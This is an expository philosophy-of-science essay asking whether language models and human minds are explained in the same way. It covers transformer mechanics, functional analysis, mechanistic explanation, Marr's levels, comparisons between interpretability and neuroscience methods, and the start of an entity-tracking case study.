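# Whether language models and human minds are explained in the same way

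## What it takes to explain an intelligent capacity

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of a text is. Almost all current ones, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use a design called the transformer, and after learning to predict text they usually go through further training that makes them useful as assistants. Their makers choose the design and the training procedure but not the internal processes that result, so researchers have to find out afterwards how a given model adds two numbers or follows a story. Their methods resemble those used to study people: they give the model tests, alter its internal parts, and compare its activity with recordings from brains. In 2025 Angius, Perconti, Plebe and Acciai argued that these strategies do not differ in kind from those cognitive science uses to explain human intelligent behaviour. This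 view, referred to here as the continuity claim, concerns how people explain these systems and leaves open whether the systems think.

Researchers in both fields usually try to explain a capacity, which is something a system can do under conditions one can specify, such as keeping track of where an object is in a story. Judging whether language models and human minds are explained in the same way requires some knowledge of the transformer and of what philosophers and cognitive scientists have counted as explaining a capacity.

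### From text to prediction

A model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in a sequence it supplies a probability given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

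Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers in its matrices, to maximize the probability the network assigns to a very large body of text. To generate text, a program samples one token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the text so far, and runs the network again.

The network turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The small transformer used as an example in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, so its embedding table alone holds about 38.6 million weights. The largest GPT-3 model, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has vectors of 12,288 numbers, 96 layers and 175 billion weights in all. The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017),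 adds sine and cosine values to each embedding to mark the token's position, because the design has no recurrence to carry word order.

The vector at each position then passes through the layers. A layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and neither of them replaces the vector. Each adds something to it:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

(These equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block in modern models.) The running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps what one layer adds available to every later layer unless something cancels it. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying the vector by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it by adding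 a vector back.

Attention is the only step at which information passes from one position to another. An attention block consists of several heads working side by side; the smallest GPT-3 model has twelve in each layer. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three weight matrices of its own, which gives each position a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position up to and including the current one, a number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. After division by the square root of the key's length, d, a function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head averages the values using those weights. For all positions at once:

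Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose there are three positions and the scaled scores are 2, 0 and 0. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the first position gets a weight of 7.39/9.39, or about 79 per cent, and the other two share the rest. The weighted sum of the values is therefore mostly the first position's value, and a fourth matrix converts this sum back to the width of the stream. Scores for later positions are set to minus infinity so that a prediction cannot draw on the text it is supposed to predict. Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it moves, and that the two can be studied separately. Heads in later layers can also use the output of earlier heads.

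The feed-forward block works on each position by itself. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function g to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

FeedForward(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

The outputs of g are the activations of the block's neurons, which typically number about four times the stream's dimensions. Ferrando and colleagues report an interpretation in which each neuron has a pattern detector (a column of the first matrix) and a vector that it adds when the pattern is present (a row of the second).

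After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary item, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A transformer with no layers can only embed a token and unembed it again, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Anything that depends on earlier text has to come through the attention heads. Because each component adds its output to a shared vector, the score for a predicted token can be split into a sum of contributions from each head and each feed-forward block, provided the normalisation is held fixed. This is a large part of why transformers are comparatively easy to analyse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the changes in newer models, such as cheaper forms of attention and feed-forward blocks split into many "experts",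 but still introduces the architecture through the same equations.

A language model can also get better at a task from material in its prompt, which complicates talk of learning. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. They gave GPT-3 a prompt containing a task description and some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, without changing its weights. On the trivia questions of the TriviaQA benchmark, it scored 64.3 per cent with only an instruction, 68.0 with one example and 71.2 with several. They deliberately left open whether the model learns something new from the examples or recognises a task it encountered in training.

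### What functions explain

Anyone with the weights could write a trained model out exactly as one enormous function. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that this description would be useless for explaining why the network does what it does in a given context. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of supposing that "it predicts the next token" or "it multiplies matrices" settles a question about causes. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, recalls an older case of the same mistake, in which someone explains why opium sends people to sleep by citing the generalisation that it does.

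In the middle of the twentieth century, the standard view was that to explain something is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. Ernest Nagel extended this account to functions in 1961. He took the statement that the function of chlorophyll is to enable plants to perform photosynthesis to mean that plants of a certain organisation in a certain environment photosynthesise, and that without chlorophyll they would not. It follows that such plants must contain chlorophyll, so for Nagel the function statement explains why the chlorophyll is there.

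Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected both parts of this account. The claims about necessary conditions are often false: surgeons have kept blood circulating with artificial pumps, and a person's left kidney has the function of removing waste although the right one would normally suffice. Even a valid deduction of a structure's presence from its function does not explain why the structure is there, just as one can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow although the shadow is not why the building is that high. In Cummins's view, a function helps to explain what the *containing system* can do, so the heart's pumping explains circulation but not the presence of hearts. McClamrock, in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, accepts this central point but thinks Cummins goes too far in separating function entirely from a structure's history. History seems to matter in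 trained networks, since training alters each weight according to its effect on the prediction.

Cummins's positive proposal, functional analysis, explains a capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities that amount to the original one when exercised in an organised way. In his example, one explains how an assembly line makes a product by dividing production into tasks, identifying the worker or machine that can do each task, and stating the order in which they do them. A worker may also be able to sing, but the worker's function on the line is whichever capacity the explanation uses. The simpler capacities need not belong to separate parts. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe, and the capacities to stir and pour belong to the whole person.

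Such an analysis can be true but uninteresting, as when we explain the sound of the circulatory system by the sounds of its organs. Cummins suggests that an analysis becomes more interesting as the simpler capacities become less sophisticated than the original and different in type from it, and as the organisation needed to produce the original capacity from them becomes more elaborate. He concludes that the more an explanation relies on organisation, the less the physical details of the particular system matter. This bears directly on the continuity claim, because a person and a machine that solve the same problem might then have substantially the same explanation. A bell and a synthesiser that make similar sounds would not, because the bell has hardly any organisation to cite.

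Cummins writes that, ideally, biologists continue the analysis until physiology takes over and ordinary physical laws account for the simplest capacities. In a 1983 book he made this a requirement. Unless someone can show how the system realises those simplest capacities, he argued, there is no reason to think that the analysis describes how that particular system does the job. For example, two programs can sort a list in different ways and return identical results, so an analysis of how one works would be false of the other.

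### Mechanisms and interventions

From the 1990s, a group of philosophers of biology and neuroscience put that realising structure at the centre of explanation. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their example is a signal passing between nerve cells. The first neuron releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the narrow gap between the cells and bind to receptors on the second neuron, changing its electrical state. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. The arrangement matters as much as the parts. Hochstein notes that the signal would not cross if the transmitter molecules were exchanged for ion channels.

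Few explanations are complete in this sense, and the same philosophers have terms for incomplete ones. A mechanism schema, such as "DNA makes RNA makes protein", is an abstract description that scientists know how to fill in with particular parts. A mechanism sketch has gaps that nobody can yet fill. It describes some parts only by their role, like a box marked "memory" in a diagram.

Interpretability researchers, who look for the internal mechanisms of trained networks, use the word "mechanism" in a similar but looser way. Barez and colleagues use it for the organisation of activations, representational units and transformations that together produce a behaviour. For them, a circuit is a part of the network's computational graph that describes such a mechanism. The entities in the mechanism may be directions in activation space, spread over many neurons, rather than things one could point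 to. Barez and colleagues also warn that a typical analysis finds one genuine causal pathway but misses the others that contribute, so many published circuits would count as sketches.

The usual account of what makes a pathway causal comes from the philosopher James Woodward. As Millière and Buckner state it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, with every other variable held fixed. Correlation is not enough. For example, researchers can train a second, small network to recover a sentence's grammar from a model's activations, but success shows only that the information is there. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond makes no use of it.

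Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate intervention with a small circuit. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate outputs 1 if the first two inputs are equal, another does the same for the last two, and a third outputs 1 if the first two gates have the same output. When all inputs are 0, every gate outputs 1. Forcing the second gate to 0 without changing the inputs changes the final output to 0, so the second gate is a cause of the output. If the second gate is instead held at 1, changing the last two inputs no longer affects the final output, which shows that their influence ran through that gate. Researchers intervene on language models in the same way when they overwrite an activation with the value it would have had on a different input, a technique called activation patching.

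Neuroscientists intervene too, with drugs, electrical stimulation, or light that switches modified neurons on and off. But they have far less access to a brain than researchers have to an artificial network, where computing power is the only limit on what can be recorded and changed. Geiger and colleagues add that many philosophers and cognitive scientists have doubted whether complete access to a brain would by itself yield an understanding of thought.

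### Three questions and a caution about tests

The neuroscientist David Marr gave one influential reason for that doubt. He held that there are three questions to answer about an information-processing system, now known as levels of analysis, and his simplest example was a cash register. The first question is what problem the machine solves, and why that one. It adds, and addition is the right operation because shoppers expect the bill to be the same whatever order the cashier rings up the goods in, and expect to pay nothing if they buy nothing. The second is how the machine represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. It might use decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying, or it might use binary. The third is what physical parts carry out the procedure, such as gears or transistors. Someone who knew exactly how the gears were arranged but had no idea of addition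 would still not know what the machine was doing.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's three questions to language models. To answer the first, researchers can look at the training objective, which, unusually, is on record because people wrote it. For the second, they can run psychology-style experiments on errors and similarity judgements, and for the third, they can study artificial neurons and circuits. Marr's levels are easily confused with the levels of a mechanism, which Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes as nested, meaning that the parts of one mechanism are themselves mechanisms with smaller parts. Marr's three questions, by contrast, are all about a single system at a single size.

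Evidence for how a capacity works often starts with a test. Researchers who study language models and those who study human minds both rely on a distinction that Noam Chomsky made standard in linguistics, between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, the observed behaviour. Someone who knows how to multiply may still fail to multiply two six-digit numbers without paper, because the task exceeds their working memory. A system can also pass a test without using the ability the test was meant to measure.

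Sceptics about language models usually argue that a model can perform well without having the competence being tested. Millière and Buckner reply that fairness requires also allowing that a model can have the competence and still perform badly. Ku and colleagues report what seems to be such a case. When models reasoned step by step in writing, they chose between gambles almost perfectly rationally. Without the written steps, their choices were noisy and sometimes took no account of the probabilities. But blaming a failure on interference with the competence requires independent evidence of that interference, and Millière and Buckner note that linguists have rarely supplied such evidence even for people. Scores alone cannot decide between the two explanations, because they do not show how the system reached its answers.

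### Whether a functional analysis can stand alone

Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation both break a system down, and Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that they are the same kind of explanation. They held that a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch, which leaves out structural details and becomes a mechanistic explanation once someone supplies them. Their main reason is close to Cummins's own requirement. If an analysis says that a system stores an item and then compares it with another, the analysis is true only if something in the system does the storing and the comparing. On this view, psychologists cannot ignore the brain, because facts about the brain can show their analyses to be false.

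Daniel Weiskopf defended the opposite view in the same year. He argued that we can use good psychological models to work out what would happen if things were different, and to guide manipulation, even when the models' components do not correspond to separable parts of the brain. Others have added cases where adding detail seems to make an explanation worse. Hochstein reports Mazviita Chirimuuta's example of models that explain a pattern of neural activity by showing that it is an efficient way to code information. Many different circuits could implement the same coding, and describing one of them would not improve the explanation. David Kaplan and Craver replied that they ask only for *relevant* detail, and that such models are abstract descriptions of mechanisms. Michael Silberstein objects that if an explanation can count as mechanistic without locating any parts, the term "mechanistic"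 may no longer exclude anything.

The meaning of the continuity claim depends on whether Piccinini and Craver are right or Weiskopf is. On Piccinini and Craver's view, a psychologist's flow chart and a circuit in a transformer are both mechanistic explanations, the flow chart less complete than the circuit, so the claim needs defending only for mechanistic explanation. But a flow chart shared by a person and a model would then be only a sketch, and we would need the missing parts to know whether they do the task in the same way. On Weiskopf's view, the shared flow chart could already fully explain both. The claim would then have to cover two kinds of explanation, and it might hold for one and fail for the other.

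The small circuit of gates suggests that the two positions may be closer than they sound. Geiger and colleagues construct a small neural network that implements the circuit under a strict test. Intervening on the network, running it, and translating the result into the circuit's terms must give the same result as translating the intervention first and running the circuit with it. This must hold for every intervention that the translation covers. The network passes, although no single unit corresponds to the first gate. That gate corresponds to whether two hidden units have equal values, and a whole row of other units corresponds to nothing in the circuit. The functional description is therefore constrained by facts about the parts, as Piccinini and Craver demand, but it doesn't need a separate part for every box, which is much of what Weiskopf wanted. How far this applies to real cases depends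 on which translations one allows. Geiger and colleagues caution that looser rules may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

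## The argument that the strategies are the same, and its history

Angius, Perconti, Plebe and Acciai (2025), in *Making sense of transformer success*, start from a puzzle. The transformer's components are fairly simple and engineers have described them in detail, yet nobody can say what it is about them that gives a model its command of language. For Angius and colleagues, this puzzle has displaced Alan Turing's question of 1950, whether machines can think, from the centre of the philosophy of AI. They think the pressing question now is *how* machines can think. They survey the attempts to answer it and compare them with explanations of people. Put into steps, their argument runs as follows:

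1. Language models now do many things with language about as well as people do, so the question to ask is how they manage it.
2. Researchers try to answer it in three ways: by functional analysis, by describing mechanisms, and by simulation.
3. Researchers who give models psychological tests are doing functional analysis, as psychologists do with people.
4. Researchers who trace circuits inside a transformer are describing mechanisms, as neuroscientists do with brains. In both fields a functional analysis is a sketch that a description of the mechanism can complete.
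5. Researchers who compare a model's activity with a brain's are using one system to predict and explain the other, as cognitive scientists have long done with computer programs.
6. So the strategies for explaining language models do not differ in kind from those that cognitive science uses for human intelligent behaviour.

Steps 3 to 5 each match a way of explaining models to a way of explaining people, so the conclusion follows only if step 2 leaves out nothing important. It seems to leave out mathematical explanations. Some researchers have proved that, under simplifying conditions, in-context learning is equivalent to a known statistical procedure, such as a form of linear regression. Angius and colleagues mention these results but set them aside as mathematical descriptions rather than mechanisms. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues for a research programme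 of this sort, called "learning mechanics", and by contrast describes mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science". Psychologists have also looked for mathematical laws, so this kind of explanation need not be a difference between the study of models and the study of people, but the argument does not cover it.

Step 5 is the loosest match, as Angius and colleagues partly acknowledge. Nobody built language models to test a hypothesis about the brain, and researchers now also use the brain to form hypotheses about the models, which is why Angius and colleagues use the term "co-simulation".

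### Whether "can" comes first

A reviewer of the paper raised an objection, which the paper calls "can comes first": it seems we may ask how machines think only once we know that they do, and philosophers still disagree about whether they do.

The reply distinguishes two senses of "possible". Something is metaphysically possible if it does not conflict with the essential properties of things. Philosophers explore this sense through imagination, as when David Chalmers asks whether a being could be physically identical to a person but have no experience. Something is empirically possible if it has happened, and the only remaining question is how. Its example is powered flight. Once people had flown, flight was no longer just something that birds and bats do, and the same laws could explain a bird, a hang glider and a jet.

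I don't think the comparison settles the matter, because nobody disputed that aeroplanes leave the ground.

Everyone grants that language models answer questions and continue stories. The critic disputes whether this amounts to thinking, and one cannot infer that it does from the fact that models do these things. Angius and colleagues seem to see the difficulty, since they add that the critic might at least concede the point "for the sake of argument", and they take no final position on whether machines think.

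A simpler reply is to drop the word "think". Researchers can ask how a model keeps track of what is in a box without deciding whether it understands boxes, but they then can't conclude anything about thinking. The flight example also shows that the same kind of explanation can apply to two systems that work differently. The same aerodynamics explains why a wing lifts a bird and a jet, but a bird gets its thrust by flapping and a jet gets it from an engine.

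### What the claim covers

Angius and colleagues' continuity claim is about strategy, and they do not defend any particular finding about language models. Some critics deny that models have a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Angius and colleagues take these critics to mean that researchers have broken the models' linguistic abilities down into the wrong parts. But a wrong analysis is still an analysis, and Angius and colleagues describe the tests as "(successful or failing) functional analysis". The continuity claim could therefore be true even if every such study so far is mistaken.

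This makes the claim hard to refute but leaves open how much anyone has explained. Angius and colleagues accept Cummins's 1983 requirement that a functional analysis explains a capacity only when someone identifies the structures that fill the roles, and they concede that this "can hardly be done" with language models. Not all their examples may be functional analyses, either. They break theory of mind down into the ability to solve various false-belief tasks, and that ability into answering a set of prompts correctly. The workers' tasks on Cummins's assembly line together produce the product, whereas correct answers to prompts are evidence that the model has a theory of mind and do not produce one.

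Whether two explanations are of the same kind depends on the respect in which one compares them. Four respects matter here:

| Respect | What one compares | How two explanations might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Form | What the explanations state | One lists parts and their activities, the other gives a law |
| Method | How researchers gather the evidence | One rests on interviews, the other on surgery |
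| Standard | What counts as success | One has to predict new behaviour, the other only has to fit past results |
| Aim | What the explanations are for | One helps a doctor treat a patient, the other satisfies a biologist's curiosity |

The argument is mostly about form, since functional analyses, descriptions of mechanisms and simulations differ in what they state. It also covers some of the method, because researchers give models tests designed for people and intervene on a network's parts as neuroscientists intervene on a brain's. Its proponents deliberately leave the standard aside. They cite Löhn and colleagues, who point out that psychologists validate a test for people over years while tests of language models go through no comparable process, but stay out of that debate.

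Researchers in explainable AI mostly want to find out why a system made a particular mistake. Angius and colleagues distinguish their aim from this, because they want to know how models work when they work well. The people whose studies they cite may want something else from an explanation.

### Hearts and watches

Even if all six steps hold and the continuity claim is true, it may tell us little about minds in particular, because the same strategies explain many other things. Angius and colleagues illustrate functional analysis with the heart, whose pumping helps to explain circulation. Functional analysis also applies to a watch, in which a spring stores energy, a balance wheel releases it in equal beats, and gears turn the hands. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that mechanistic explanation is common in biology, physics and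 economics as well as in cognitive science. Meteorologists use simulation to study storms. If we replaced "human intelligent behaviour" in the conclusion with "the circulation of the blood", most of the argument would still hold.

Even then, the claim would still have some content, because it would contradict anyone who thinks that engineers can infer a model's abilities from its design, or that "it predicts the next token" is the whole explanation. But people who find the claim interesting presumably want it to mean more than this.

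A defender can try to strengthen the argument by finding something that explanations of minds have and explanations of hearts lack. One candidate is representational content. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that has causal effects, from its content, what that state is about. In a language model, the vehicle might be a direction in activation space and the content might be the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues point out that when interpretability researchers explain a model's output by its "features", they give a representational explanation, because what the internal states stand for is supposed to make sense of what they cause. Cardiologists do not explain a heartbeat by what a valve represents. The hands of a watch do represent the time, but only to the wearer, and what they represent plays no part in how the watch works.

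Another candidate is rational norms. Cognitive scientists often work out what an ideal reasoner would do and then study how people depart from it. For example, the probability of an event and the probability that it does not happen must add up to one:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

Someone who thinks rain is 60 per cent likely and no rain 50 per cent likely has made two judgements that conflict. Ku and colleagues recommend checking language models for the same kind of conflict by eliciting a model's probabilities for related events, seeing how far their sum is from one, and treating a systematic departure as something to explain. Hearts are also subject to norms of a sort, since they can fail to pump as they should, but they cannot make judgements that conflict.

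These two features rule out hearts and watches, but I doubt that they rule out Marr's cash register.

A cash register represents numbers, and there is a correct total for it to reach. The difference seems to be that its designers decided what its internal states stand for, whereas researchers have to discover this for people and trained networks, and often disagree. A version of the continuity claim worth testing would therefore be that researchers have to discover what the internal states of both people and trained networks represent, and that they judge the behaviour of both by norms it may fail to meet. The six steps do not establish this claim, because it concerns how researchers arrive at explanations and what standards they apply, as well as the form the explanations take.

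Claims about content, meaning what an internal state represents, call for particular caution. Williams and colleagues call the idea that features are a network's basic components a "working assumption" of the field, and add that it needs a theory of what makes an internal state stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Sparse autoencoders redescribe a layer's activity as a combination of many patterns, only a few of them active at once. Angius and colleagues similarly observe that these patterns are only vectors of numbers until someone interprets them. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) adds that layers and attention heads do not map cleanly onto psychological notions such as working memory, so similar behaviour can make two explanations look more alike than they are. However, philosophers have not agreed on a theory of content for brains either, so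 the lack of one does not separate the two fields.

### Borrowing from biology and from psychology

The objection that any two sciences of complicated systems would use similar strategies also bears on the history. If AI researchers took their strategies from biology in general, the resemblance to cognitive science is only what one would expect. The resemblance would mean more if they took their strategies from the study of minds.

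Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that once AI systems are complex enough, researchers should study them as they would study organisms, using strategies that have worked in the life sciences. The main ones are decomposition (splitting what the system does into sub-functions), localisation (assigning each sub-function to a part) and recomposition (building the system up again to see whether the account was right).

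Their main case is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. For each neuron in the early layers, Olah's team generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They grouped the neurons by what these images showed, then traced the connections back from the neurons that seemed to detect curves. To check whether these neurons responded only to certain curved objects, the team tried artificial curves with different fills and colours, and the neurons responded to those too. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a blank network by hand, following the team's account of the circuit, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the team could explain in a few sentences how it combines simple filters into lines and lines into curves.

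Rabiza discusses the same case and considers whether a neural network is a mechanism at all. Strict mechanists want an explanation to specify every causally relevant part, including its physical structure. Most networks have no physical neurons, because a computer simulates them by multiplying matrices. Rabiza replies that a network's description still limits what kind of machine can run it, and so counts as a mechanism sketch. This qualifies step 4 slightly. Neuroscientists leave gaps in their sketches mostly because they do not know what fills them, whereas interpretability researchers leave out the hardware because they do not need it.

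The same strategy could be used to explain a liver, so nothing in it is specific to minds. Kästner and Crook's aim also differs from that of cognitive science, since they want explanations that make AI systems safe to use. They give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not predicted this. Researchers could explain it once they had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook imagine what such a weakness would mean in a system that scans for weapons at an airport. Doctors also want to predict and prevent failures, so a practical aim does not by itself distinguish explaining AI from explaining people.

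*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) draws the comparison with psychology most clearly. In the 1950s many academic psychologists were behaviourists, who held that they could explain behaviour by stimulus and response without referring to anything in the mind. Behaviourism struggled to explain language acquisition, problem-solving and working memory, and in the 1960s psychologists turned to mental representations and processes. Davies and Khakzar see a similar change under way in AI. Researchers used to ask which parts of an input mattered most to an output, or what change to the input would have changed the output. Now they increasingly ask what a network represents ("semantic interpretation") and what operations it performs on those representations ("algorithmic interpretation").

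The parallel is useful but not exact. Davies and Khakzar themselves say that the two approaches to networks began at about the same time and complement each other, but behaviourists and their critics did not see their own approaches that way. Williams and colleagues also object to opposing behaviour to mechanism, because careful study of behaviour is one of the main ways to find out which mechanisms are plausible. The psychologists of the 1960s also did not examine brains. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, recall that early cognitive scientists thought behaviourism insufficient but neuroscience premature, as long as nobody knew which algorithms the neurons carried out. Researchers who trace circuits in a transformer are doing something closer to the neuroscience that those psychologists put off.

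Researchers have borrowed Marr's levels from the study of minds more widely than any other idea, but they have applied them to different things. Davies and Khakzar describe earlier work by Hamrick and Mohamed that applied the levels to training. For a network that learns to play games, the problem was to choose actions that bring the most reward, the algorithm was the learning procedure, and the implementation was the choice of architecture and settings. This analysis does not describe what the trained network does inside. Ku and colleagues apply the levels to the trained model and pair methods for studying brains with methods for studying networks. For example, they pair optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on and off, with activation patching.

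Keller and Eisenmann explain why the middle level is the hard one for language models. We know the hardware, the matrix multiplications and the training objective, so we seem to have an answer at every level, but we could not have predicted from them what the models would be able to do. Connecting the levels is also difficult. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, by an AI researcher trained in cognitive science, reports that a simplified version of a network can behave just like the original on familiar data but fail on unfamiliar data where the original succeeds. The researcher has found cognitive science more useful for its techniques, such as experimental design and controls, than for its discoveries about natural intelligence.

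### Probes, similarities and lesions

Several methods for looking inside neural networks closely resemble neuroscience methods that have known problems. In one, called probing, researchers train a small network to recover information such as grammar from a model's activations. Kästner and Crook cite Ivanova and colleagues for the view that probing derives from multivariate pattern analysis, in which neuroscientists train a classifier to identify what a person is looking at from a pattern of brain activity.

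In both fields, finding information in a system does not show that the system uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from each. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but activity in only some of these regions predicts how people categorise the object. Language models encode grammatical properties that they don't need for their task, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model uses a property. A powerful enough probe can also learn the answers by itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that many badly controlled probes seemed to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones.

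Similarity analysis helps researchers compare a brain with a network even though the two have no parts in common. They present a set of stimuli to one system, measure how alike its activity patterns are for each pair of stimuli, and compare the resulting table of similarities with the table for another system. Neuroscientists use this method, but language researchers also came to it through their own work on word vectors. Critics of that work soon found that the geometry of the vectors reflected a word's frequency more than its meaning. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* similarly warns that analyses that focus on the strongest signals can be misleading, because networks often represent simple or common features more strongly than complex or rare ones, even when both matter equally to the computation.

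Interpretability researchers "ablate" an attention head by removing its contribution and watching what changes, as neurologists have long inferred a brain region's function from what patients lose when a lesion damages it. Hu and colleagues describe how this can go wrong in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. Sudden silencing seems to also upset other circuits that the region feeds into. In transformers, ablation can instead understate a head's importance, because later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

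Combining several interventions can tell us more than using one alone. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, mice had to wait before making a movement, and neural activity on both sides of the motor cortex predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each side could apparently keep the plan and restore it to the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

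Hu and colleagues also find that the two fields changed what they looked for in much the same order. Neuroscientists first studied single cells that responded to an edge or a face, and some proposed "gnostic cells" that each represented one object. They later studied patterns across many cells, and then how these patterns develop over time. Researchers studying image networks also began with single units that seemed to detect objects, then found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance.

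It is unclear how much of this was borrowing. Olah's team openly took the idea of recurring circuit "motifs" from systems biology, but Hu and colleagues stress that the study of image networks repeated the history of neuroscience *despite* the precedents. The repetition may be better evidence for the continuity claim than the borrowing is. Copying a method shows only that researchers thought it would work, but if researchers in both fields meet the same problems and arrive at similar solutions, the reason may be that the systems themselves are similarly hard to study. But these are problems of finding out how a large network encodes and uses information, and they would presumably arise in studying a fly's brain as well as a human one.

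### A disputed word and some shared meetings

The history also shows that calling research "mechanistic" is weak evidence that it gives a mechanistic explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word in AI. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research finds the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output. In the broad technical sense, it is any research on a network's internals, causal or not. The other two senses are cultural and can refer to the work of one community or to interpretability research as a whole.

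Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while working on image networks, to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight the pixels that mattered most to an output. Some researchers now want to reserve the term for an account of the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most of the early work under that name, including work on the induction head, a circuit that Angius and colleagues use as their main example of a mechanism. Under the narrower definition, the induction head is only part of a mechanism, and step 4 relies on it.

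Olah's approach was new in computer vision but less so in the study of language, where researchers had been probing networks and looking for meaningful neurons since about 2016. The newcomers who turned to language models from 2021 often did so because they feared that such models could threaten human existence. Until 2023, they shared most of their work on blogs and forums. Established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old methods, but many later adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability" because work under that name was drawing interest and funding.

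Meetings have since brought some of these groups together with people who study minds and brains. *UniReps*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, dealt with the similar representations that brains and artificial networks form in response to similar stimuli. NeurIPS later hosted CogInterp (2025), a workshop on "cognitive interpretability", whose organisers want to describe what lies between a model's behaviour and its circuits, much as cognitive science describes what lies between a person's behaviour and their neurons. CogInterp's *Accepted Papers* include one that uses cognitive models to interpret how language models trade one value off against another, and one on symbol processing in transformers that Davies co-wrote.

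The organisers clearly think the two sciences can share strategies, but they observe that AI researchers have not yet widely adopted many of cognitive science's theories and experimental tools, partly because the communities are separate. If the organisers are right, the continuity claim fits the studies Angius and colleagues chose better than it fits AI research as a whole.

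## Entity tracking: from a measured capacity to its parts

Readers following a recipe or a story have to keep track of where things are as they move. Linguists call this entity tracking, and *Making sense of transformer success* lists it among the capacities of language models that researchers have explained by functional analysis. It is a convenient first case for the continuity claim because the questions that test it have definite answers, and because researchers have also looked inside the models for the parts that carry it out.

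### Seven boxes

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) tests whether models can keep track of what is in a set of boxes. In one item, Box 2 contains a guitar, Box 6 contains a glass and a knife, and five other boxes contain other things. Five operations follow: the glass moves from Box 6 to Box 4, a gift goes into Box 5, the guitar moves from Box 2 to Box 6, milk goes into Box 4, and a mirror and a sheet come out of Box 3. The model then has to complete a sentence about what Box 6 contains. The right answer is the guitar and the knife, and an answer with a missing or extra object counts as wrong. This is a two-operation question because only two of the five operations affect Box 6.

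The task is artificial because Kim and Schuster found that most questions in an earlier test required no tracking. In that test, Li, Nye and Andreas trained a probe to recover the contents of beakers from a model's activations, and it was right about 75 per cent of the time. But in most questions the beaker either had not changed or ended up empty, often after an instruction to drain it that was enough to give the answer. On the remaining 12.4 per cent of questions, the probe was right 3.1 per cent of the time.

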